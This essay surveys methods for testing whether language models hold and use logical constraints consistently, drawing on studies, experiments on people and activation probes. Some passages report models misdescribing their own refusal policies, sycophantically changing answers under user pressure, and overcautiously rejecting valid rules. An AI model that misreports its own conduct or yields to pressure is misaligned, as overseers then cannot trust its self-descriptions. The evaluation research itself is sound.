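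Entailer's baseline of 86 to 88 per cent is not comparable with the 72.5 per cent that Macaw scored on BeliefBank, although both figures are 1 − τ. Entailer is about 14 times larger than that version of Macaw, was trained for this kind of task and answered different questions. Above all, Entailer generated its own rules, while BeliefBank's came from databases, so Entailer was more likely to accept the rules it was scored on. Its higher score could reflect a more coherent model, easier questions or rules it was more likely to accept, and the two papers give no way to tell these explanations apart.

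### Rules that a model writes but may not accept

When a model gives a reason for an answer, it seems to have shown already that it treats the reason as support for the answer, so the fourth step may look unnecessary. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) relied on this idea. Its method, named after Socrates' way of drawing out what people believe, has a model explain why a statement is true and why it is false, then explain those explanations. A solver then chooses the most consistent set.

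In one example, the model denies that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars "because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". Jung and colleagues infer from this that the model takes the second fact as a reason against the first statement. They never ask it whether the rule is valid. One version of their method weights the rule by how likely the model is to write the explanation after each answer:

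weight = P(explanation after "false") ÷ [P(explanation after "false") + P(explanation after "true")]

If the two probabilities were 0.006 and 0.002, the weight would be 0.75. This measures which answer the explanation tends to go with, not whether the model treats one as implying the other. The main results used the verdicts of a separate inference model instead of these weights, so the rules became external constraints.

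The method raised GPT-3's accuracy on one common-sense test from 58.1 per cent with ordinary prompting to 72.5 per cent. But Kassner and colleagues object that nobody checks the generated rules against the model, so they may be rules "that the model itself may not believe". REFLEX also produced some bad rules. For example, from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement, Entailer generated the conclusion that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

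Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 100 rules it had generated was accurate, and it rejected 21. People who checked the rules agreed that 19 of those 21 were invalid. The rejection rate may be unusually high because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's output to favour certain words, which may have produced some odd rules. Still, an evaluator who treated all 100 rules as GPT-4's beliefs would have been wrong about roughly a fifth of them, judging by its later answers.

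The people also judged that 39 of the 79 rules GPT-4 accepted were invalid. This matters a great deal if the goal is a list of true rules, but less for a test of inconsistency, because a false rule that the model sincerely accepts is still one of its beliefs and can contradict the others. But accepting so many invalid rules may mean that the model agrees too easily, so false partners are needed here too.

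### Conflicts with rules the model never mentions

Self-generated rules are also limited to the connections the model happens to make. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that a missing rule contributed to about 30 per cent of the failures. For instance, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive losing a lung. The model had not generated the rule that a person with two lungs can survive without one, so the solver found no conflict.

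A model might well accept a rule that it did not generate, if someone asked. A consistency score based only on self-generated rules therefore misses any contradiction that depends on such a rule. REFLEX reduces this problem by generating reasons for every option and for the negation of every statement, but it cannot remove the problem because the reasons still come from the same model.

The omissions could also make a model look more consistent than it is, since it may follow the rules it states without prompting more often than the others it endorses. Suppose an evaluator takes 200 applicable rules from a database and the model endorses 150. It states 60 of these without prompting and violates three of them, or 5 per cent. It violates 18 of the other 90, or 20 per cent. A test limited to the 60 would give a violation rate of 5 per cent, while the rate for all endorsed rules is 14 per cent.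 These numbers are invented, but the comparison would be easy to run.

It is better for the evaluator to propose the rules and for the model to accept or reject them. The evaluator can safely use rules from a database, because breaking a rule counts as internal inconsistency only if the model accepts that rule. The model's own rules can be added to the list if they pass the same question test.

### Predicting answers from related facts

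A test can also ask about related facts instead of explicit rules. In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) examined whether a model's knowledge of the background to a question predicts whether it answers correctly. For each question in a common-sense test, they took related facts from ConceptNet and turned them into simple questions, such as whether books are used for school. Some of the smaller models answered "yes" so often that they appeared to know more than larger ones, so the researchers paired each true fact with a false one.

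The background score was the average of a model's accuracy on the true facts and on the false ones. *Conceptual consistency* was how well this score predicted which of the main questions the model would get right. Consistency generally rose with model size but was about the same at 30 and 66 billion parameters, the largest sizes. Sahu and colleagues describe the overall level as moderate.

Part of the rise may come from the measure, average precision. A useless predictor scores roughly the share of questions that the model gets right. If one model answers 40 per cent correctly and another 70 per cent, they would score about 0.4 and 0.7 even if their background knowledge predicted nothing.

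A low score is also not evidence of contradiction, because the researchers chose facts that share concepts with the question rather than facts that entail the answer. For example, knowing that trees grow on mountains does not settle whether mountain peaks usually rise above the tree line. The method is better for judging where a model is likely to be reliable than for finding contradictions between its beliefs.

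### When two question formats disagree

A model may also accept a statement in one format and fail to apply it in another. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) found this with negative facts, such as "lions do not live in the ocean". They used 4,000 items from ConceptNet, half true and half false. In one task, the model answered a yes/no question ("do lions live in the ocean?"). In the other, it wrote a short factual sentence from keywords ("lion, located at, ocean") and had to add the "not" itself.

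With two worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT, answered 86.1 per cent of the questions about false items correctly but wrote a suitable negative sentence for 48.7 per cent of those items. An 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model scored 81.0 per cent on the questions and 15.9 per cent on the sentences. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT, which scored 85.7 and 78.4 per cent with ten examples. Chen and colleagues call this mismatch between a model's answers and its sentences "belief conflict".

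The result matters for constraints because "no bird is a fish" is also a negative fact, so a model might accept it when asked and still write text that ignores it. This conflict need not be between two beliefs. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to the training text, which seldom states what is not the case, and to words that often appear together. For example, worms and birds often occur in the same sentence, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. If a model denies this when asked directly, the claim more plausibly reflects a writing habit than a belief about worms.

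An experiment with different input supports that reading. When the researchers gave the model a question instead of keywords and asked for a sentence, it did almost as well as on the yes/no task. They suggest that the model in effect answered the question first and then wrote the sentence. An evaluator who finds such a gap should report both results rather than treat the worse one as the model's "real" belief.

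A stricter check is to ask the model to judge its own work. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked in a separate query whether the result was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement so that a score of 1 would match chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it disagreed with itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini scored 0.03, or about 1.5 per cent.

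The model gives both answers here, so their disagreement does not depend on an external answer key. But a model could know what a slant rhyme is and still produce a bad one, just as a person can know the rules of the sonnet without being able to write one. In a related test, models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, then misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples for the concepts they had defined. A model's statement of a rule is therefore weaker evidence that it holds the rule than the same statement would be from most people.

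### Auditing models against their own policies

The same approach works for rules about behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of potentially harmful request. Five questions covered the model's default response, when it would refuse, when it would comply, whether the framing of a request mattered, and a one-sentence summary. A judge model classified each policy as absolute refusal, refusal with conditions, refusal that also depended on framing, or too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models actual requests in new conversations and compared their responses with their stated policies.

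| Model | Policies of absolute refusal | Policies too vague to test | Agreement between policy and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agreement score is the share of usable requests on which the model behaved as its policy predicted, averaged over the categories with a testable policy. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, said it always refuses requests for religious proselytising, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and broke this policy in all ten basic tests.

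Unlike most tests, the audit marks models only against rules they have stated, as a test for internal inconsistency must. But its prompt demanded precise criteria and warned that a test would follow, which Mittal acknowledges may have pushed models towards more absolute commitments. A model might also use "proselytising" only for attempts to convert a particular person, and so treat a general post about Hinduism as acceptable. In that case, it either misdescribed its policy or understood the category differently from the evaluator.

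o4-mini's lead is also less clear than it looks. The model often declined to describe its policy, and multiplying its score by the share of policies that were testable lowers it to 0.57. The audit also counted a refusal when the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked a request before the model could respond, so some of the agreement may be due to the filter. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with DeepSeek-V3.1 on 156 of the 180 classifications, and 18 of the 24 disagreements were about o4-mini.

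A stated policy also differs from a constraint such as "no bird is a fish" because it is partly a prediction of the model's own behaviour. If the model breaks the policy, it may have described itself inaccurately. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the description, but the model need not hold two incompatible beliefs about the world.

### What a "no" to the rule shows

If a model rejects a constraint when asked about it, the question test gives no grounds for counting its violations of that constraint as internal inconsistencies. But the rejection is only moderate evidence that the model does not hold the constraint, because something else could have caused it to answer that way.

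The wording of the question can bias the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that, in English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. A bias towards "no" makes a model seem to reject the rule that every sparrow is a bird when asked "Is every sparrow a bird?", and to accept the rule that no animal is both a bird and a fish when asked "Can any animal be both a bird and a fish?" Each rule therefore also needs a reversed question, for which the opposite answer means acceptance.

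The evaluator should also keep their own opinion out of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that user pressure during questions about moral judgements made models lean more towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and pressure type, and more towards "yes" in nine.

A model can also answer "no" because it interprets the rule more strictly than the tester does. One rule from Wang and colleagues was that if a person's job requires a skill, and cooking a certain food requires the same skill, the person can cook that food. GPT-4 rejected it on the grounds that cooking also takes knowledge of recipes and techniques. The researchers marked this as a mistake and attributed it to excessive caution, possibly learned from human feedback. But GPT-4's answer was defensible, since a job can require a skill that the person doing it lacks.

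The best follow-up is to ask for a counterexample. If the model names a real one, the constraint is false or too broad, and the evaluator should correct it or remove it from the test. If the model cannot name one but accepts the constraint for an invented animal, it probably objected to the wording. The evaluator can then rephrase the question or look for signs that the constraint affects the model's other answers. If the model replies that some amphibians are fish and gives the olm as its example, its two beliefs about olms are consistent with its view of amphibians. Its error is about zoology, so it needs a correction about olms rather than a reminder to check its answers against each other.

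## Testing whether the model uses the constraint

A model can endorse the rule that no amphibian is a fish and still call an olm both an amphibian and a fish. It can also fail a question test because of the wording, yet follow the rule whenever it talks about animals. In a use test, the evaluator changes the conditions under which the model answers questions about olms and checks whether the answers change as the rule predicts, without asking about the rule itself.

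*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a simple test of this kind for single claims. After a model makes a false claim, it gets a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether it believes the claim. A grader decides whether the reply fits the claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. The last two categories are worth copying because counting every hedge as a failure to use a rule would overstate how many rules the model lacks.

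### Supplying one belief and asking about another

The easiest way to test whether a model uses the constraint is to put the "if" part in the prompt and ask about the "then" part. Kassner and colleagues did this with Macaw, although their aim was to improve its answers. Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills. When the prompt began with its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, it answered "no". The prompt did not mention any link between fish and gills, so the link must have come from Macaw.

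They ran the whole BeliefBank test with three earlier answers in each prompt and compared several ways of choosing them:

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Constraints met | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 69.3 |
| Random answers about other animals and plants | about 74% | about 72 |
| Random answers about the same animal or plant | 72.3% | 77.8 |
| The most relevant answers about the same animal or plant | 81.0% | 79.5 |

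Relevant facts made Macaw more consistent, while random facts about a swallow made it more accurate but no more consistent. Macaw had probably learned some of the rules it was breaking and followed them more often when given the relevant fact. Kassner and colleagues suggest that context can clear up an ambiguous word, since "a swallow has wings" points to the bird. But random facts about the swallow would often do that too, so it can't be the main reason that relevant facts raised consistency.

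It is hard to say which rules, because the published result is an average over all of them. Macaw's usual mistake was to say "yes" too often, so part of the gain may come simply from the word "not" in the prompt making "no" more likely. The random answers probably also contained negations, but the researchers do not report matching the two sets on how many they contained.

An evaluator can deal with this by asking two questions after the same context. Suppose the prompt says that an olm is an amphibian. If the model uses the rule about amphibians and fish, it should become less willing to say that an olm is a fish. It should not become less willing to say that an olm is a predator, because amphibians can be predators. A neutral sentence, such as "An olm lives in caves", gives the starting point for both questions. The effect of the rule is then:

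effect = (fall in "yes" to "fish") − (fall in "yes" to "predator")

Each fall is the probability of "yes" after the neutral sentence minus the probability after the sentence about amphibians. In an invented example, the probability drops from 0.70 to 0.25 for "fish" and from 0.80 to 0.72 for "predator", so the effect is 0.45 − 0.08, or 0.37. The 0.08 is general drift towards "no". A test with only the "fish" question would count this drift as part of the rule's effect.

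Probabilities are more sensitive here than yes-or-no answers, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the answer at "yes". *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes how to get them from a commercial model by reading the log probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens. Li, He and Li found that a probability from the first token can differ a lot from one that the model writes down, so the evaluator should use one method throughout.

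That paper studies persuasion, and its prompts argue for a wrong answer by appealing to evidence, a source's credentials or emotion. Any of these appeals could change a model's answer even when no rule is involved. The context in a use test should therefore be a bare statement, without phrases like "experts agree" or hints about which answer the evaluator wants.

### Asking the questions together

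Kassner and colleagues print an exchange in which a system says that oxygen is colourless, that oxygen is blue, that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. A natural question is whether a model would still answer this way if it had to give all four answers at once.

Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, made that comparison with British employment cases, in which a tribunal cannot normally hear a claim that arrives after a legal deadline. They took six judgments and assessed one of them under two laws, which gave seven cases. Each model answered six questions about a case, either in six separate requests or in one. Four rules link the answers:

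- The last day on which the claim could have been in time is the deadline.
- The number of days late is the date of the claim minus the deadline.
- The claim is in time exactly when the number of days late is zero or less.
- The claimant complied with the deadline exactly when the claim is in time.

All four are true by arithmetic or definition, so the test needs no answer key.

| Model | Contradictory cases, asked separately | Contradictory cases, asked together | Correct verdicts, separately | Correct verdicts, together |
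|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

(The totals differ because some answers were unreadable.)

When gpt-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, had to give its answers together, they obeyed all four rules in every case. When the questions came separately, the model had to work out the dates again for each one, and the results did not match. The details suggest that this caused the contradictions, rather than a failure to apply rules the model already held. All four contradictions involved the first two rules, which are about dates, and the model's verdict always agreed with its own count of days late. Testing the first rule in effect means asking for the deadline twice in different words, so a model that breaks it may have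 no steady belief about the deadline. The checks on rewording and repetition should therefore come before this test.

Llama 3.1 8B had a different problem. In the joint condition, it wrote down both dates but got the subtraction wrong in all six cases. It never contradicted its own verdict about whether the claimant had complied. Telling this model that days late equals one date minus the other would probably not help, because it can't subtract dates reliably.

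Joint answers can also agree simply because a model works out one date, perhaps wrongly, and derives everything else from it. A fall from five correct verdicts to four is weak evidence when there are only seven cases, but Zhyrko and colleagues are right to warn against treating consistency as a sign of accuracy.

Asking for everything in a single request does not guarantee consistency either. In another of their experiments, models gave a deadline, a verdict and their working in one response. Across three GPT models, the verdict contradicted the working in six of 21 responses, and in all six the model called a late claim timely. The models gave the verdict before the arithmetic, so they may have committed to it too early. An evaluator who asks questions together should vary the order of the questions.

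Each answer becomes part of the context for the next one, and a model's beliefs may shift as the context grows. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested for such shifts in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so that a model's skill at the task could not be mistaken for consistency, and compared its beliefs before and after extending the context. Further pre-training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs steadier, but the models with that training also made more logical errors. Larger size alone did not make beliefs steadier. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency need not go together. If a model's joint answers contain no contradictions, they are consistent at least on the surface, but a tester must compare them with the model's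 separate answers to find out whether its beliefs changed along the way.

### Experiments in which people revise their answers

A third kind of use test shows the model two of its earlier answers and lets it change them. The best designs come from experiments on people, where the same question arises of whether someone who contradicts themselves has broken a rule of their own.

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, gave 500 American adults one of four sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Half the participants answered in roughly this order, and 20.5 per cent of them gave inconsistent answers. The others answered in reverse, so they thought about mammals and hair before whales, and only 8 per cent of them were inconsistent. The third question is about the constraint, so participants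 supplied the rule as well as the two beliefs. "I don't know" was always an option, and anyone who chose it counted as consistent.

Sommer and Lombrozo attribute the difference to what is accessible in memory. People can believe all three statements of an inconsistent triad for years if they never bring them to mind together. When participants then saw all their answers at once, those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to change one. Of the 83 people who revised, 69.9 per cent reduced an inconsistency.

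Some participants may have changed how they read a question rather than what they believed. A second experiment, with 274 people, tested for this by adding deliberately ambiguous sets. For example, someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks do not, and that male ducks are ducks. The first answer is reasonable if they took the question to be about species of duck. After deciding whether to revise, people said whether the problem lay in their answers or in how they had read the questions.

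Among people who answered the ambiguous sets inconsistently, 8 per cent blamed their answers and 87 per cent blamed their reading of the questions. For the ordinary sets, such as the one about whales, the figures were 42 and 56 per cent. The measure separates the two kinds of question, but more than half of the people who contradicted themselves on the ordinary sets still blamed their reading. Some of them may have done so to save face.

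The researchers counted an inconsistency as true only if the person had no chance to learn anything between the answers, the answers were plausibly beliefs and not guesses, and the person admitted the conflict. Only 8 per cent of participants in the second experiment met all three conditions, although 21.9 per cent had given inconsistent answers to an ordinary set. A similar gap between contradictory answers and contradictory beliefs would not be surprising in a language model.

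### Endorsing a rule, breaking it and reconciling

Economists have added a stage in which people first say which rules they accept. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Their 110 participants, mostly students, endorsed a rule by letting it choose a lottery for them with real money at stake. Each rule had an opposite. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that the same person should prefer C to A. Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent.

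They then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to lead people to break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it in 30 per cent of decisions, and people who had not endorsed it broke it in 24 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that endorsing a rule made people more likely to follow it.

In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

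| What people did | After breaking a standard rule (468 cases) | After breaking an opposite rule (124 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as cases in which people saw their own choices as mistakes. But in the second column, people also changed their choices a fifth of the time to obey rules that the researchers had deliberately made unappealing, so some revision is just compliance with whatever is on the screen.

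The finding has survived only in part. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, giving more equal weight to each person and accounting for the relation between one person's choices. People revised more readily for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six pairs. The standard rules in those two pairs were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B.

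Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 new participants online. People who had endorsed and broken it changed their choices to repair 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. There was still an effect, but it was much smaller than in the laboratory. Fifty-one per cent of the online participants endorsed the opposite rule, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on endorsement.

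They suspect that the other rules are harder to understand, since three of the four involve mixing lotteries. Someone may accept such a rule, break it and fail to see the conflict, even with everything on one screen. A refusal to revise is therefore weak evidence that the person rejects the rule.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) take up a different criticism, that the design makes people look fonder of the rules than they are. A sensible rule seems more attractive next to an absurd one. Also, only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it could revise, which left out those who had rejected it from the start.

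In their version, 237 participants saw four standard rules and no opposites. The researchers described the rules neutrally as "choice assistants", used lotteries in which a person might reasonably break a rule to avoid later regret, and let everyone revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Endorsement now ranged from about 40 to 83 per cent, depending on the rule. Again, people who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

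The researchers could clearly classify a violation in about a quarter of the 948 combinations of person and rule. In roughly 70 per cent of these, the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. In the other 30 per cent, the person accepted the rule and corrected the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck found the opposite pattern. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because they used different lotteries and partly different rules. But how often people revise their choices clearly depends a great deal on how the experimenter presents the choice.

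### A reconciliation test for a model

Some of these problems are easier to solve with a model than with a person. An evaluator can start a new conversation for every item, so a sensible rule never has to appear next to its absurd opposite. The evaluator can also test the same model in every condition, whereas a person who has seen the rule cannot forget it.

Other problems are worse. Changing an answer costs a model nothing, and models often give way to a user who seems to doubt them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed people the rule during the last stage, which was fair because those people had already endorsed it. If a model has never learned that Firm B took over Firm A's staff, a prompt that states the rule will teach it. The model can then correct its answer about Ana without ever having contradicted itself. The test should therefore show only the answers, as follows:

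1. **Choose conflicting pairs.** Take pairs of stable answers that break a true constraint, such as "yes" to an olm being an amphibian and "yes" to its being a fish. Leave out cases in which the model merely lacks a belief about the second statement.
2. **Add control items.** A *consistent pair* breaks no rule, such as "yes" to a frog being an amphibian and "no" to its being a fish. A *false-rule pair* breaks only a false rule, such as "yes" to an olm being an amphibian and "yes" to its being a predator. A *single answer* is one half of a conflicting pair on its own.
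3. **Show the answers neutrally.** In a new conversation, give the questions and the model's own answers in random order. Say that it may change any of them or none. Do not mention a rule or a conflict.
4. **Offer a way to blame the question.** Let the model say that a question has two readings, and ask what they are. This option comes from Sommer and Lombrozo's second experiment.
5. **Ask for reasons last.** Record the final answers first, so that the request for a reason cannot prompt a change.
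6. **Repeat the test.** Sample each item several times, with the answers in both orders.

Consistent pairs are necessary because some models reject their own correct answers when those answers are repeated to them. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) asked six models to confirm facts they had just stated, and none confirmed them all. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as his birthday in the next sentence. Current models are much better, but a model that treats any repeated answer as a hint that it was wrong would look very willing to correct its contradictions.

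When two "yes" answers conflict, changing either one removes the conflict, so a model that changed one at random would always seem to move towards consistency. The false-rule pair measures how often the model makes such changes without good reason, because it has the same two "yes" answers but no conflict.

A model that sees its claim that an olm is a fish might correct itself by checking what it knows about olms, without using any rule about amphibians. Showing the model that single answer tests for this. If it isn't using the rule, it should correct itself just as often when the answer about amphibians is missing.

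Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

| Answers shown | Share in which the model changes an answer |
|---|---|
| Conflicting pair: amphibian "yes", fish "yes" | 58% |
| Single answer: fish "yes" | 30% |
| False-rule pair: amphibian "yes", predator "yes" | 21% |
| Consistent pair: amphibian "yes", fish "no" | 9% |

The 58% in the first row is too high an estimate of how often the model recognised its contradiction, because the single answer accounts for 30 of those percentage points. A cautious estimate of the effect of seeing the two answers together is therefore 28 points. That would still be decent evidence that the model holds the rule, and Worsnip's account of incoherence predicts such revisions.

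The model's reasons can help with individual cases. If it says "An olm is an amphibian, so it can't be a fish", it has stated the rule without prompting, which it has not done if it only says "I was wrong, olms are not fish". But a model can invent a reason after the fact, so the comparison between the rows should count for more than the explanations.

A capable model may break constraints so rarely that each has only one or two conflicting pairs. The evaluator can then pool constraints of the same kind, such as all the exclusivity rules about animals, but can no longer tell from the pooled result which of them the model holds.

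### Facts that models know but do not use

Tests of knowledge and use sometimes give very different results for the same fact. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) tests whether models use facts such as that Stockholm is in Sweden. In one item, the premises are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that Anne is not in Sweden. The conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm has the form of a valid argument (P or Q, not Q, therefore P), but anyone who knows where Stockholm is will reject it. In a matching item, "Germany" replaces "Sweden" and the conclusion is acceptable.

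The researchers had each model complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in", and removed 20 cities that at least one model got wrong. They then tested seven models on 12,800 pairs of items, minus any that used those cities, with ten wordings of the question. Some pairs were about categories instead of places, such as trumpets and brass instruments. A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the bad conclusion and accepted the good one, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

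Llama 3 8B did best, with 60.9 per cent. Gemma 2 27B scored only 7.1 per cent, and GPT-4o was also below chance. Both accepted every good conclusion, but they accepted nearly all the bad ones too. Gemma was also the most confident of the seven models about which country each city is in, so being confident of a fact didn't guarantee using it.

The scores don't clearly show that these models failed to use the fact. The questions included "Do the Premises entail the Conclusion?" and "Can the Conclusion be deduced from the Premises?" In formal logic, the answer to both is "yes" regardless of where Stockholm is. Chan and colleagues wanted the answer that people normally give, but a model may have treated the question as a logic exercise and ignored geography for that reason. Asking whether everything in the premises could be true would test the constraint better, because a model can answer that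 correctly only if it uses the fact.

The facts also seem to have had some effect on the models' confidence, even where the final answer didn't change. All six models for which the researchers could measure confidence gave a wrong "yes" a lower average probability than a correct "yes". The averages were 77 and 90 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For Gemma the difference was tiny, with averages of 98 and almost 100 per cent.

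Ambiguous names cause a different kind of failure. Sedova and colleagues chose 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. All six models could describe either meaning when the prompt specified it. The researchers then asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked which meaning the model had used, but not whether the date was right.

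The models picked the correct meaning 80.0 per cent of the time, or 90.5 per cent when the prompt also gave the type, as in "company Apple". The figures were 74.5 and 85.1 per cent for the meaning that a model did not favour. Popularity explains many of the errors. When asked for Amazon's gender, none of the models interpreted the name as referring to the mythical warriors.

Mixtral answered that question by saying that Amazon is a company and so has no gender. It applied the rule that companies have no gender, but it misread the name as the company's and kept that reading, so it rejected the question.

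### What a failed use test leaves undecided

Suppose a prompt states that an olm is an amphibian, and the model still answers that an olm is a fish. The model may not hold the rule, but the other three explanations of a violation remain possible, and the test adds some of its own. The model may have doubted the prompt and used the rule to give up the belief that an olm is an amphibian instead. Asking again at the end whether an olm is an amphibian would reveal this. If the model already denied that an olm is a fish before the prompt, its answer had no room to improve, so a lack of change would not show whether it used the rule.

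Trying the same prompt on familiar cases helps narrow down the cause. If it works for frogs, newts and toads, the model very probably has the rule and the problem is with olms. If it fails for all of them, the rule may be missing, or the model may have it in a form it can state but not apply. Given Llama's trouble with subtraction, it makes sense to try an easier inference of the same form before settling on either explanation.

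The evaluator can also name the rule and see whether the model corrects itself, but only after all the other tests. A correction doesn't show whether the model already had the rule, because a model that only needed a reminder would give the same corrected answer as one that had just learned the rule from the prompt.

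## Testing for the constraint in the model's activations

When a use test does not show whether a model lacks a rule or fails to apply it, an evaluator with access to the model's activations can also probe them for the rule.

### How an internal probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). A token's activations can depend on the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole sentence.

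Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled statements, such as "Surat is in India" (true) and "Palembang is in the Dominican Republic" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer, often only those of the last token.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved numbers. The model itself does not change.
4. Test the classifier on statements that it did not see in training.

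The usual choice is a *linear* classifier. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b and converts the total to a probability:

p(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. The weights define a *direction*, and the probability rises as the activations move along it. Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones.

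The test in step 4 is reliable only if the training and test data are split well. Dies and colleagues used about 55 per cent of their statements for training, 20 per cent for calibrating the probe and choosing a layer, and 25 per cent for testing. They also kept each city, drug or word in only one of the three parts, so that a high test score could not come from having trained the probe on the same cities, drugs or words.

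These tests require access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the probe. Outsiders can probe open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not models they can reach only through a commercial interface. The models in the studies below have at most about 73 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

### A probe for constraints

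An evaluator can look for constraints by replacing the statements about cities with rules. The evaluator labels "no bird is a fish" and "every sparrow is a bird" as true, and "no bird is a predator" and "every bird is a sparrow" as false. If the probe classifies "no amphibian is a fish" as true when it was not trained on that rule, the activations for the rule resemble those for other true rules. This is some evidence that the model represents the rule as true.

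A probe's success is evidence of the constraint only if the probe had no easier way to get the answer. A random split might put "no bird is a fish" in the training data and the equivalent "no fish is a bird" in the test, so it is better to hold out whole topics, for example by training on animals and testing on places. The evaluator should also hold out whole relations. A probe trained only on rules about categories may have learned what true category rules look like, and testing it on rules about parts or locations would expose this.

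Base rates can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of the rules beginning with "no" are true, but only 20 per cent of those beginning with "every" are. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that used only the first word would be right 85 per cent of the time. A probe that scores 86 per cent on such a set has learned almost nothing about birds. The evaluator should balance the labels within each form of rule, or at least compare the probe with a predictor that uses only those rates.

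Even a balanced test doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In a *control task*, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

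| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was as accurate as the linear probe, but it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

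To adapt this check to rules, the evaluator could assign a random label to each pair of categories, such as birds and fish, and use the same label for several wordings of that pair. The control needs its own split, with the same pairs in training and test but in different wordings. If every test pair were new, no probe could do better than chance on random labels, so the control would be uninformative.

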